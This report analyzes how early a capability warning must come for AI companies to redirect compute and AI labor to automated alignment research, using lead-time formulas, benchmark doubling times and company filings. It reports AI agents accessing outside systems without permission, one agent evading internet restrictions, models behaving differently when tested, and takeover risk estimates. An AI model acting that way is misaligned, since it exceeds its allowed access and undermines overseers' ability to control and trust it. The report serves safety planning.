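# How early a warning must come for automated alignment work to be ready in time

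## What would a warning set in motion, and why might it come too late?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and how to check that they do. Much of it is experimental. For example, a researcher finds that a model lies to users or flatters them, changes the training, and tests whether the fault has gone and whether a new one has appeared. AI companies expect AI systems to do a large part of this work in future, an approach called automated alignment research. Some proposals would have companies move computing power ("compute") and AI labor from other uses to alignment when measurements show that dangerous capabilities are close. The move takes time, and even an accurate warning doesn't help if the danger arrives before the alignment work is done.

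### Why companies plan to give the work to AI

Few people work on alignment. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, roughly 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and about six times as many did by 2025, still a small part of AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all claim that their models already help to build the next ones. If AI labor multiplies the speed of work on making models stronger while alignment research continues at the pace of several hundred people, alignment falls behind. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, says the companies fear humanity getting "left in the dust".

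Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, gives much the same reason in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Making superintelligence safe plausibly requires a huge amount of difficult work that may have to be done very fast, and human researchers are slow and scarce. His milestone is an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. With such an AI, a company could get the results that human labor would have produced, but much sooner. OpenAI's former Superalignment team set nearly the same goal in 2023.

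Some automated alignment work already succeeds on a small scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 trained models further to remove one known fault at a time, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). In an early trial with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher, about 2,400 training examples brought an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment scores. Those scores cover only the ten faults the agents were treating. People had already described each of these faults and found a way to score it, but they may not have done so for the faults of a much stronger model.

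*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that developers could become convinced that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no AI worker tried to deceive them. Researchers cannot directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, so they study proxies for it, and errors in that work are likely to be harder to find when AI systems did the research. An alignment result is therefore useful only after someone has checked it, and checking takes time too.

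### The same chips

AI labor runs on chips that could be used for other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The chips are largely interchangeable. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic also says in the filing that demand has historically exceeded capacity. The safety share is the fraction of compute or AI labor that goes to safety research, including alignment. A company can raise it only by taking from capability research or serving customers.

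Which one it takes from matters for timing. In Gan's model, if customers give up the compute, every new capability still arrives on its old date. If capability research gives it up, the frontier slows, so alignment gets more chips and more months to use them. (There is a price: the company also spends longer at each risky level of capability, and customers wait longer for better models.)

Compute used for safety research is hard to separate from compute used for capability research, because an experiment can make a model both safer and stronger. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that does both as capability research. Under a looser rule, a company could meet a promise about the share of its compute that goes to safety mostly by relabeling what it already does.

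### The window

Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* gives the fullest account of the plan's logic. He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI labor makes AI systems more capable, and those systems supply better labor. In the safety loop, safe AI labor goes into alignment research, risk assessment, and ways to hold capability back when necessary. That progress lets developers safely use stronger AI, which does better safety work. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or else restrain it.

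Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can radically improve safety work but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions in place against them. Better precautions widen this range by raising its upper limit. If a company or government can slow AI development only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for doing so within this range, because capable AI can then do safety work during the extra time. He is not dogmatic about this, since practice at slowing down early might make it easier to slow down later. He also grants that people have good reason to distrust anyone who promises to race ahead now and slow down just before AI becomes too dangerous.

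Carlsmith also does not claim that the range exists. Any AI good enough to transform safety work might also be able to take over. Developers might fail to get useful work out of AI systems that are capable of it. Or the range might exist but progress might pass through it too fast for it to matter, which is why the timing of a warning is important. Some people reject the whole approach. As Carlsmith understands their view, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that humans with enhanced abilities must make the crucial progress first, and that this requires a long pause. If they are right, automated work would not help, however early the warning came.

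In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra said the default path from automated AI research to superintelligence that nobody can control might take 12 months. She also mentioned six months and two years, and the host, Rob Wiblin, summarized her view as "perhaps a year or less". Cotra led grantmaking for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy in 2024 and later joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do. These figures are one well-informed person's judgments, and nobody has yet observed such a period.

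Cotra expects the window to last about as long as she thinks the plan needs, which leaves almost no margin. She said the window has to last at least six months or a year by default, and people have to be able to notice that they are approaching it. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman in days or weeks, she thinks the plan would fail. It could also fail in a longer window if the AI systems of that period were brilliant at capability research and poor at everything else. She is less worried about this for alignment, because much of it resembles ordinary machine-learning research. Given a clear early warning, she would prefer to stretch the year into ten or more.

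Cotra does not expect benchmark scores alone to make anyone sound an alarm, because models keep reaching the top of each benchmark without yet threatening the world. It would take a visible speed-up in a company's own research to convince people, and she calls that signal very clear but very late.

### A warning that is correct and useless

Suppose a car's fuel light comes on when there is enough petrol left for 40 kilometres, but the next filling station is 60 kilometres away. The light is accurate, but the car still runs out of petrol 20 kilometres short of the station. The driver would need an earlier warning or a spare can of petrol, and a more accurate gauge wouldn't help.

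The warning is a trigger, a measured condition that should set off a shift of compute and AI labor to alignment research once an AI system meets it. The condition might be a benchmark score or the amount of a company's own research that AI does. The danger point is the capability level by which checked alignment methods must be in use.

After the signal first appears, the response time is how long it takes to produce checked, usable alignment results, and the warning time is how long it takes for capability to reach the danger point. If the response time is longer than the warning time, the warning comes too late, however accurate it is. Because nobody knows either time exactly, a trigger must provide a lead time equal to the response time plus a margin for uncertainty.

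Both clocks start when the signal appears, not when somebody notices or believes it. A company that argues over its own measurements for a month has used up a month of warning. It then has to move the compute, build what AI workers need to do research at scale (problems, data, test environments, scoring and review steps), let them work, and check what they produce.

If a company needs nine months to respond (an invented figure) and the window lasts twelve months (Cotra's default), a signal on the first day of the window lets the company finish with three months to spare. An equally accurate signal four months in leaves only eight months, so the company finishes a month late. An earlier trigger leaves more time to respond, but it is also more likely to be a false alarm, one that fires when the danger is not near. A company that gives up customers or research speed for a false alarm may be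 slower to act on the next warning.

### One large shift, or a schedule

A company could plan to move a large part of its compute and AI labor to alignment as soon as AI reaches a stated capability threshold. Until then, it can devote a small share to safety. That leaves more for other work if the danger turns out to be far away, but most of the response still has to be carried out after the threshold is crossed.

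Or the company could follow a schedule that raises the safety share as capability increases. It would spend money earlier, and some of that spending would turn out to be unnecessary, but part of the compute, research tasks and experience would already be in place when the danger gets close.

Cotra favors the schedule because, she says, any plan that needs a large corporation to do something very abruptly faces "big headwinds". She also thought the most likely way for the whole plan to fail was that companies would never redirect their AI labor to safety on any scale. At the time of the interview, she said, the companies had given no figures for how much of that labor would go to safety.

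*Safety tax functions* shows how the designs are related by treating the resources that safety requires as a function of capability. In one such function, safety permanently requires a constant fraction of resources. In another, safety is a problem that is solved once, after which spending can stop. With a threshold, the safety share changes abruptly as capability grows, while with a schedule it changes gradually.

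Real proposals can mix the two. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time AI models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of overall capability, and to raise that share as capability rises further. ptd cites an estimate that AI able to outperform top human experts would score about 210. The five-point gap is small, equal to one doubling of METR's time horizon on an older conversion that ptd also cites. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. ptd concedes that 25 percent so close to the danger is not enough, but defends the figure as something companies might accept and later build on.

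### Wait, start early, or change nothing

The case for waiting is that later AI systems will do the work better. Carlsmith lists "premature effort" among the concerns about his own proposal: people might spend time on work that would have been far more efficient once AI was one step more capable. A stronger version holds that most of the safety work that matters will happen shortly before the danger arrives, and that today's work is marginal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that this view reflects a shortage of ideas, but acknowledges that it has some logic. Today's experiments, after all, have to use weak substitutes for models that do not exist yet.

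Those who want to start early answer that the shift itself takes months, and that AI may speed up capability research before it speeds up alignment research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because they offer clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insight. The forecast should not carry much weight, since it rests on about a week's thought and a model its author calls highly uncertain. Another reason to start early comes from Gan's model, in which safety knowledge reduces the risk at every later step, so knowledge that arrives earlier reduces the risk at more steps.

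The two camps disagree less than it seems. Waiting improves the quality of the research, but it is largely the preparation that takes months: agreeing on who decides, building tasks, and setting up review. A company could prepare now and leave most of the research to later models. The argument for waiting applies to preparation too if tasks built for today's AI workers turn out to be useless for later ones, which is an empirical question.

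Michael Dickens doubts that a large shift will happen. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, he points out that AI companies already employ many human researchers and put only a small minority of them on alignment. He expects them to use human-level AI in the same way. He also expects the leading company to have a rival a few months behind and to keep saying that it cannot slow down.

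A commenter on the post questions whether this would make the plan fail. Suppose a company devotes 5 percent of its resources to alignment both now and when it has human-level AI. The labor in that 5 percent will be far more powerful by then, even if the company reallocates nothing. The compute will grow too. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, so the amount in a constant 5 percent share doubles as well.

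But capability research grows with the same chips and models. If safety gets 5 percent and capability gets 50 percent, the ratio stays at one to ten, so a constant share is enough only if AI labor gets better at alignment at least as fast as alignment gets harder. According to the reply, one reason for hope is that a shortage of compute may hold back capability research more than alignment, though the chance of success probably keeps rising with the resources spent. Dickens thought 5 percent might be enough but probably would not be.

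Safety's share of AI labor could also fall, which would be worse than keeping it constant. Cotra imagined a company with AI labor equal to 100,000 very capable people, with only 100 of them, or 0.1 percent, working on safety. That could still be more safety labor than the company had before. Holding the share at 5 percent would put the equivalent of 5,000 people on safety, and nobody would have to notice a signal or move any chips first. Somebody would still have to build tasks for those 5,000 and check their results.

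## How is the required lead time worked out?

Building tasks and checking results are two of the six steps in a company's response to a warning. The response time depends on how long each step takes and on which steps have to wait for others.

### The longest chain of steps

Suppose the steps take the following times, all of them invented for illustration.

| Step | Length | Can start when | Ends in week |
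|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the signal | 2 weeks | the signal appears | 2 |
| Decide to act | 4 weeks | the company has detected the signal | 6 |
| Move compute | 5 weeks | the company has decided | 11 |
| Build tasks for AI workers | 6 weeks | the company has decided | 12 |
| Do the research | 6 weeks | compute and tasks are both ready | 18 |
| Validate the results | 4 weeks | the research ends | 22 |

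One after another, the steps would take 27 weeks. The company finishes in 22 because it moves the compute while it builds the tasks.

Project planners call the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before the critical path, and only time saved on that chain brings the end forward. If the company moves its compute in one week instead of five, it still finishes in week 22, because the tasks aren't ready until week 12. If it cuts task building from six weeks to two, it gains only one week, because the compute then arrives last, in week 11. Each week saved on the decision brings the finish forward by a week, because nothing else happens while the company is deciding.

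The stages could overlap more. A small team could start on tasks before management has decided anything, since that needs few chips. Reviewers could check early results while the research continues, though AI workers might spend weeks building on a result that later fails its check. Some validation must still come at the end, because nobody can test the finished methods together before they exist.

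Detection time also includes the wait for a measurement. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. If a company tests its models every two months, it can lose up to two months of warning before the next test begins.

### From months to a capability level

A company that wants a trigger to fire six months before the danger has to translate those months into a level of a capability measure it can watch, because nobody knows the date of the danger in advance.

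This is easy if the measure doubles at a regular pace. The 22-week response plus a margin of four weeks gives a lead time of 26 weeks, or six months. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles one and a half times in that period. Counting back from the danger point, the trigger must sit one and a half halvings lower, at about 35 percent of the danger level. In general:

trigger level = danger level × 2^(−L/d)

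Here L is the lead time and d is the doubling time, both in the same unit. The table gives the trigger as a percentage of the danger level.

| Doubling time | Lead time of 3 months | Lead time of 6 months | Lead time of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 89 days | 49% | 24% | 6% |

Doubling the lead time squares the fraction of the danger level at which a company must act, so a company that responds slowly must act at a much lower level. With a doubling time of four months, a company that needs twelve months of warning must act at one eighth of the danger level, when many people will reasonably doubt that the danger is close.

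If the danger point is a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks (another invented figure), a six-month lead time puts the trigger at 88 hours for a doubling time of seven months, 57 hours for four months and 39 hours for 89 days. With a twelve-month lead time and a four-month doubling time, the trigger is 20 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it could not have measured any of these levels with confidence.

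METR has since extended its test, and its November 2026 update includes tasks that would take humans far longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But the problem remains. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

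The calculation can also return a trigger that AI has already passed. In this example, a twelve-month lead time and an 89-day doubling time put the trigger at tasks of about 9 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, can do 12-hour tasks. A company that believed these inputs should start at once instead of waiting for a warning.

### Which doubling time?

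The seven-month figure comes from the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software and research tasks and then tested AI models on the same tasks. The best models' time horizon at a 50 percent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper already noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The whole series since 2019 again gave about seven months (196 days). Models since 2023 gave 131 days, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161, and models since 2024 gave 89 days. The starting date explains much of the difference, but the tasks matter too. The old tasks gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so the new version shortened both figures by about a fifth. The 89-day figure is the least secure of the three, because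 METR gave no confidence interval for it and had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR corrected an error in its method in March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the later fit since 2023 as about 129 days.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a different skill, finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and uses the time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this horizon has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, about half the doubling time AISI had estimated three months earlier. Leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster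 trend. AISI also fitted a trend to METR's software results at 80 percent success and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

Anthropic says the length of task that AI can do doubles "roughly every four months", compared with every seven months previously. Its examples show less regular growth. The best Claude model could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half in March 2025 and 12 hours in March 2026, so the doubling time was 2.7 months in the first year and 4 months in the second.

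Several recent estimates of the doubling time are near four months, but they are not independent. AISI's 4.2 months comes from METR's data, and Anthropic cites METR too. Other measures give slower growth. The safety firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 for attacks on computer systems, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found a doubling time of about a year for tasks that models complete without writing out their reasoning. At that rate, a six-month lead time would put the trigger at 71 percent of the danger level. A company therefore needs the doubling time of the specific measure it has chosen for its trigger.

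Four months seems a fair central value for the doubling time on software tasks, but overestimating it is worse than underestimating it. A trigger at 35 percent leaves one and a half doublings. If the true doubling time is seven months, the company gets ten and a half months of warning and starts four and a half months earlier than it had to. If it is 89 days, the company gets 19 weeks, and its 22-week response finishes three weeks too late.

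### How large a margin?

Shops face much the same problem when they restock. Imagine a bakery that uses 20 kilograms of flour a day and waits five days for a delivery. It expects to use 100 kilograms while it waits. If it orders when exactly 100 kilograms are left, it will run out about half the time, because some deliveries are late and some days are busy. So it orders earlier, at a stock level called the reorder point:

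reorder point = expected use during delivery + safety stock

The safety stock depends on how much use during delivery varies and how often the bakery is willing to run out. If that use follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 kilograms, a safety stock of 33 kilograms is enough for 95 percent of deliveries, and the bakery should reorder when its stock falls to 133 kilograms. To cover 99 percent, it should reorder at about 147 kilograms.

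For AI, the stock is the number of doublings left before the danger point, and the delivery is the arrival of checked alignment results. If each doubling takes four months, a five-month response uses up one and a quarter doublings. The margin in the lead time serves as the safety stock.

Here the response may run long and the danger may also arrive early. Say the response takes five months on average with a standard deviation of 1.5 months, and the danger's arrival has a standard deviation of two months. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, their combined standard deviation is 2.5 months (the square root of 1.5² + 2²). The trigger then depends on how sure the company wants to be:

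- With the six-month lead time used so far, the company is in time in about 65 percent of cases.
- For 90 percent, it needs a margin of 3.2 months and a lead time of 8.2. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger falls from 35 to 24 percent of the danger level.
- For 99 percent, it needs a lead time of 10.8 months and a trigger at 15 percent.

Bell curves probably understate the lead time the company needs, because research can overrun by much more than it can finish early. If one validation in three fails, and each failure adds ten weeks of research and checking, the company still finishes in 22 weeks two times out of three. But the average rises to 27 weeks, and the company needs 42 weeks or more one time in nine. The errors may also be correlated, since faster AI progress brings the danger closer but may also speed up the alignment research.

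The bakery can learn from hundreds of past deliveries, but AI companies have no record of moving their compute and labor to alignment after a signal, so somebody has to guess how much the response time might vary. Choosing between 90 and 99 percent is a separate decision that depends on how bad it would be to finish late compared with starting too early.

### Does the response fit the window?

The takeoff period is the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. In a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), the period lasts 18 months if companies go at full speed, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent. With rules that limit how much risk each company may run, that chance falls to around 40 percent while the United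 States stays ahead of China.

These figures are judgments, which the group offers as examples. It says it is "highly uncertain" about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

Although a five-month response takes less than a third of the 18-month takeoff period, whether it is ready in time depends on when the danger point comes. With the 8.2-month lead time from above, the trigger could fire almost ten months into the period if the danger point is at the very end. If the danger point is halfway through, at nine months, the trigger must fire in the first month. If it is at five months, the company has to start about three months before AI fully automates coding. The AI Futures Project also warns against waiting for agreement that AI has reached the coding milestone, since AI might pass more dangerous milestones before people agree.

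The research group EleutherAI has built an exploratory model that illustrates the same point with a different measure. The model starts when AI labor doubles the speed of AI development compared with humans working alone. It estimates when a fifth of AI behavior becomes uncooperative, meaning that it tends to make later systems harder to oversee. On the median path that ends badly, this happens once AI labor has grown tenfold, about 1.4 years after the start. In the fastest failures, it happens once AI labor has doubled, after about five months. AI labor doubles every five months in both cases, so the warning is a year shorter in the fastest failures because the danger arrives at a lower level of AI labor.

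Some people think there is less time than this. TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. If the true figure is six months, a company that needs 8.2 months of warning should have started already. Christiano concludes that development should pause.

### What has to be true for the formula to work

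The formula needs a known danger level, and nobody has one. Overestimating that level by a factor of two shortens the warning by exactly one doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, a company that places the danger level at 160 hours and plans for six months of warning will get only two months if the true level is 80 hours. The four months lost are longer than any delay in the table of steps.

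Measurement error can have the same effect. In an unreviewed post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to almost five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. An error that shifts the trigger and the danger level equally cancels out if the company expresses both on the same scale, but not if it gets the trigger from a benchmark and the danger level from an argument about real work, such as "AI that can do a month of a researcher's job".

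The formula also treats capability as a single quantity and every doubling as equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated from the shorter tasks would therefore be too short for the longer ones.

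Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The rate doubled in seven months, but it cannot keep doubling, so a company would have to convert it into some other measure before using the formula. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks AI can handle is far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, and is growing more slowly. If he is right, a trigger built on METR's trend would fire too early. But weakness at real research would also lengthen the response. In METR's November tests, Newsroom America reports, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. AI workers with that weakness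 would need more human help to build alignment tasks.

Finally, the calculation requires steady growth, but growth may be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

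Suppose a company sets its trigger at 35 percent of the danger level, expecting a doubling time of four months, and the doubling time drops to two months just as the trigger fires. The remaining one and a half doublings now take three months instead of six. When the danger level is reached, the company is in week 13 and has moved its compute, built its tasks and done one week of alignment research.

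## How long does a company take to notice a signal and move its compute?

The 22-week schedule gave a company two weeks to detect a signal, four to decide and five to move its compute. None of those figures came from a real company. Testing rules and the dates of several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long detection and decisions take. The best evidence on how long it takes to move compute is the stock-market filing that Anthropic made public on October 26, 2026.

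### How often companies test

AI companies do most of their dangerous-capability testing when they have a new model. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic reported such tests in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report that accompanies the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, assesses risks including sabotage by the company's models. Version 3.0 of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires a new Risk Report every three to six months.

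Earlier frameworks specified how often to run the tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required them every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts better algorithms. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in effective compute.

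If a company tests every three months, a capability that appears at a random moment goes untested for six weeks on average, and for up to three months. The test then takes at least a week. In the worst case, the company detects the signal in week 14 instead of week 2. Nothing else can start until then, so its checked results arrive in week 34 instead of week 22. If capability doubles every four months, then by the time that late test begins, the model is already almost 70 percent above the trigger level.

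A model can also have a capability that a recent test missed. Better prompts or tools can make it more capable after the test, without new training. It might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which is why Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for this. Staff may also use a new model inside the company for weeks before its formal tests are complete.

Anthropic's index of AI-led research shows how much can change between two readings. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude would have crossed a hypothetical 10 percent trigger in late April if its share rose by the same number of points each month, or in late June if it rose by the same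 percentage each month. Anthropic may have had readings from the months in between, but the public first saw the index on September 17.

Companies can monitor their AI agents much more closely than this. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks all their actions before they take effect, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Whether anyone notices an early sign of danger in one of those transcripts therefore depends largely on how well the software ranks them.

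### When the test is too easy

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This works as long as the model fails many of the longer tasks. METR has a 16-hour limit because, when a model completes most of those tasks, the curve crosses 50 percent beyond the longest ones, where there are no results to fit it to.

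Suppose models become dangerous when they can do tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. If the length of the tasks they can do doubles every four months, a trigger that gives six months' warning has to be set at 59 hours. If the company's test tasks give reliable readings only up to 16 hours, it has to extrapolate for the last seven and a half months before a model reaches the trigger.

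The company could instead set the trigger at 16 hours, the highest level it can measure. It would then have to act thirteen and a half months before the danger rather than six, with a greater risk of a false alarm. METR's longer tasks from November raise the highest measurable level, but detecting the later trigger requires tasks of well over 59 hours, and timing a human expert on one of those takes more than a week.

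### Four incidents as measurements of delay

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic accessed external computer systems without permission. Several of the dates are public, so these incidents are a rare record of how long a leading AI company takes to learn what its own systems have done.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. The Medicare case in the table concerns a portal of the US health insurance program for older people. Anadolu Agency reported the breaches by Anthropic's models during badly configured tests, and the Press Trust of India reported the September incident at OpenAI.

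| Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July 11–13 | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 | OpenAI moved to contain the agents, and on August 18 announced a two-week pause in some training |
| Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI learned of it in August | OpenAI told the government on September 10 | OpenAI announced a wider pause by September 25 |
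| Anthropic's models breach three organizations, from April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic halted external cyber tests and paused some training for several weeks |
| Agent in an OpenAI training run gets around internet restrictions, September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 | OpenAI stopped the run, then announced the wider pause |

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack nine days after it began, four days after the victim had gone public. OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident six to eleven weeks after it happened, and the government heard about it after exactly twelve weeks. Anthropic's breaches were disclosed three to four months after the first one, though the company may have known for part of that time.

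The public report of the September incident came at most five days after the event. OpenAI was probably watching its agents more closely by then, but one case is weak evidence that detection has improved. The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually found, so typical delays could be longer.

People outside the company can notice an intrusion, because it has a victim who may complain and it leaves traces on somebody else's computers. They are unlikely to notice when a model becomes able to do a month of research, so the company depends on its own tests to detect that kind of rise in capability. It can schedule those tests, though, which it can't do with an accident.

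The responses also give some evidence of how long a decision takes. OpenAI announced its training pause 29 days after tracing the Hugging Face attack, close to the four weeks the schedule allowed for a decision, but the pause may have begun earlier. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September it stopped the affected run and announced a much broader pause within five days. News reports disagree about the reason for the broader pause. The Press Trust of India points to the September incident, while the Associated Press points to the probing of government sites.

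All of these were decisions to stop something. Management can order a pause without knowing what will happen to the idle chips. A shift to alignment research also requires someone to choose the projects and decide which team loses its compute, and that team will argue against it. Five days is therefore probably too short an estimate for a decision to make that shift.

### What can move in days

Anthropic relies heavily on software to make its chips interchangeable. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent years building a system that assigns jobs to four families of chips across several cloud providers. Changing a job's priority in such a system should take hours or days.

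The chips that serve customers are especially easy to reassign to alignment work because they can also run automated researchers. An automated researcher is a running copy of a model, much like the copy that answers a customer's question. Suitable chips are harder to find for alignment experiments that involve training, which may need many chips with fast connections between them.

Some hardware will be poorly suited to its new use. Gan points to a warning in Anthropic's filing that, if the company's needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit them. Most of Anthropic's chips also belong to other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with compute while competing with it, and Anthropic says in the filing that they could put their own needs first.

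### What contracts prevent, and what they don't

Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments to future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion. About $417 billion of this is for deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion by some point in 2029. The SpaceX deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

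The company cannot easily get out of these payments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report on an earlier, confidential version of the filing, which put the total at at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80 percent of that came from commitments that Anthropic either could not cancel or would have to pay even if it did not use the chips.

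A contract to rent chips doesn't usually restrict which research they are used for, so Anthropic could move a quarter of its capacity to alignment tomorrow without changing its bill. The difficulty is that chips taken away from serving customers no longer earn the revenue that pays for them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that customers can leave at any time, while the commitments stay fixed.

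Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers, and took in $16.29 billion in revenue. Moving 5 percent of all its compute from those customers to alignment would have cut the compute serving them by almost a fifth. If revenue had fallen in proportion, Anthropic would have lost roughly $500 million a month. The real loss might be smaller, because demand exceeds supply and Anthropic could drop its least profitable business first.

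The same amount of compute would have been about 7.5 percent of what went to training, research and internal use, and taking it from there would have caused no immediate loss of revenue. Capability research is also the cheaper source in Gan's model if it takes more than 64 percent of compute. By these accounts, Anthropic may be above that threshold, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. But that 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research alone could be below 64 percent.

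Extra chips bought after the signal would probably arrive too late. Anthropic attributes part of its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. If a new order takes that long, chips ordered on the day of the signal would arrive at the end of Cotra's twelve-month window or up to six months after it.

### Using the chips that are about to arrive

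A company whose compute is growing fast can also give safety research the chips it has already ordered. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, doubling every six months. If its stock of chips grew at that rate, it would be 26 percent larger after two months. If safety research started with 5 percent of the compute and received all the new chips, it would have almost 25 percent of the larger total after two months, without taking chips from any other team. If compute doubled only once a year, the same rise would take four months.

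The calculation is optimistic because spending isn't the same as physical compute, new capacity arrives in large batches, and other teams have already planned around that capacity. Those teams would see the loss of promised chips as a cut. Still, withholding new chips from a project is easier than removing chips it is using.

How companies divide their compute already changes considerably within a year. Paying customers accounted for at most 44 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent a year later. The amount spent on them more than doubled, but their share fell because spending on other uses grew faster. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. These shifts show that large changes are possible, but companies made them over months and for commercial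 reasons, so they are weak evidence of how fast a company could make one for safety.

### People

In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to other work while it was also strengthening its alignment and security work. That group was a quarter the size of the roughly 600 people who worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025. Management can evidently reassign a large group within weeks.

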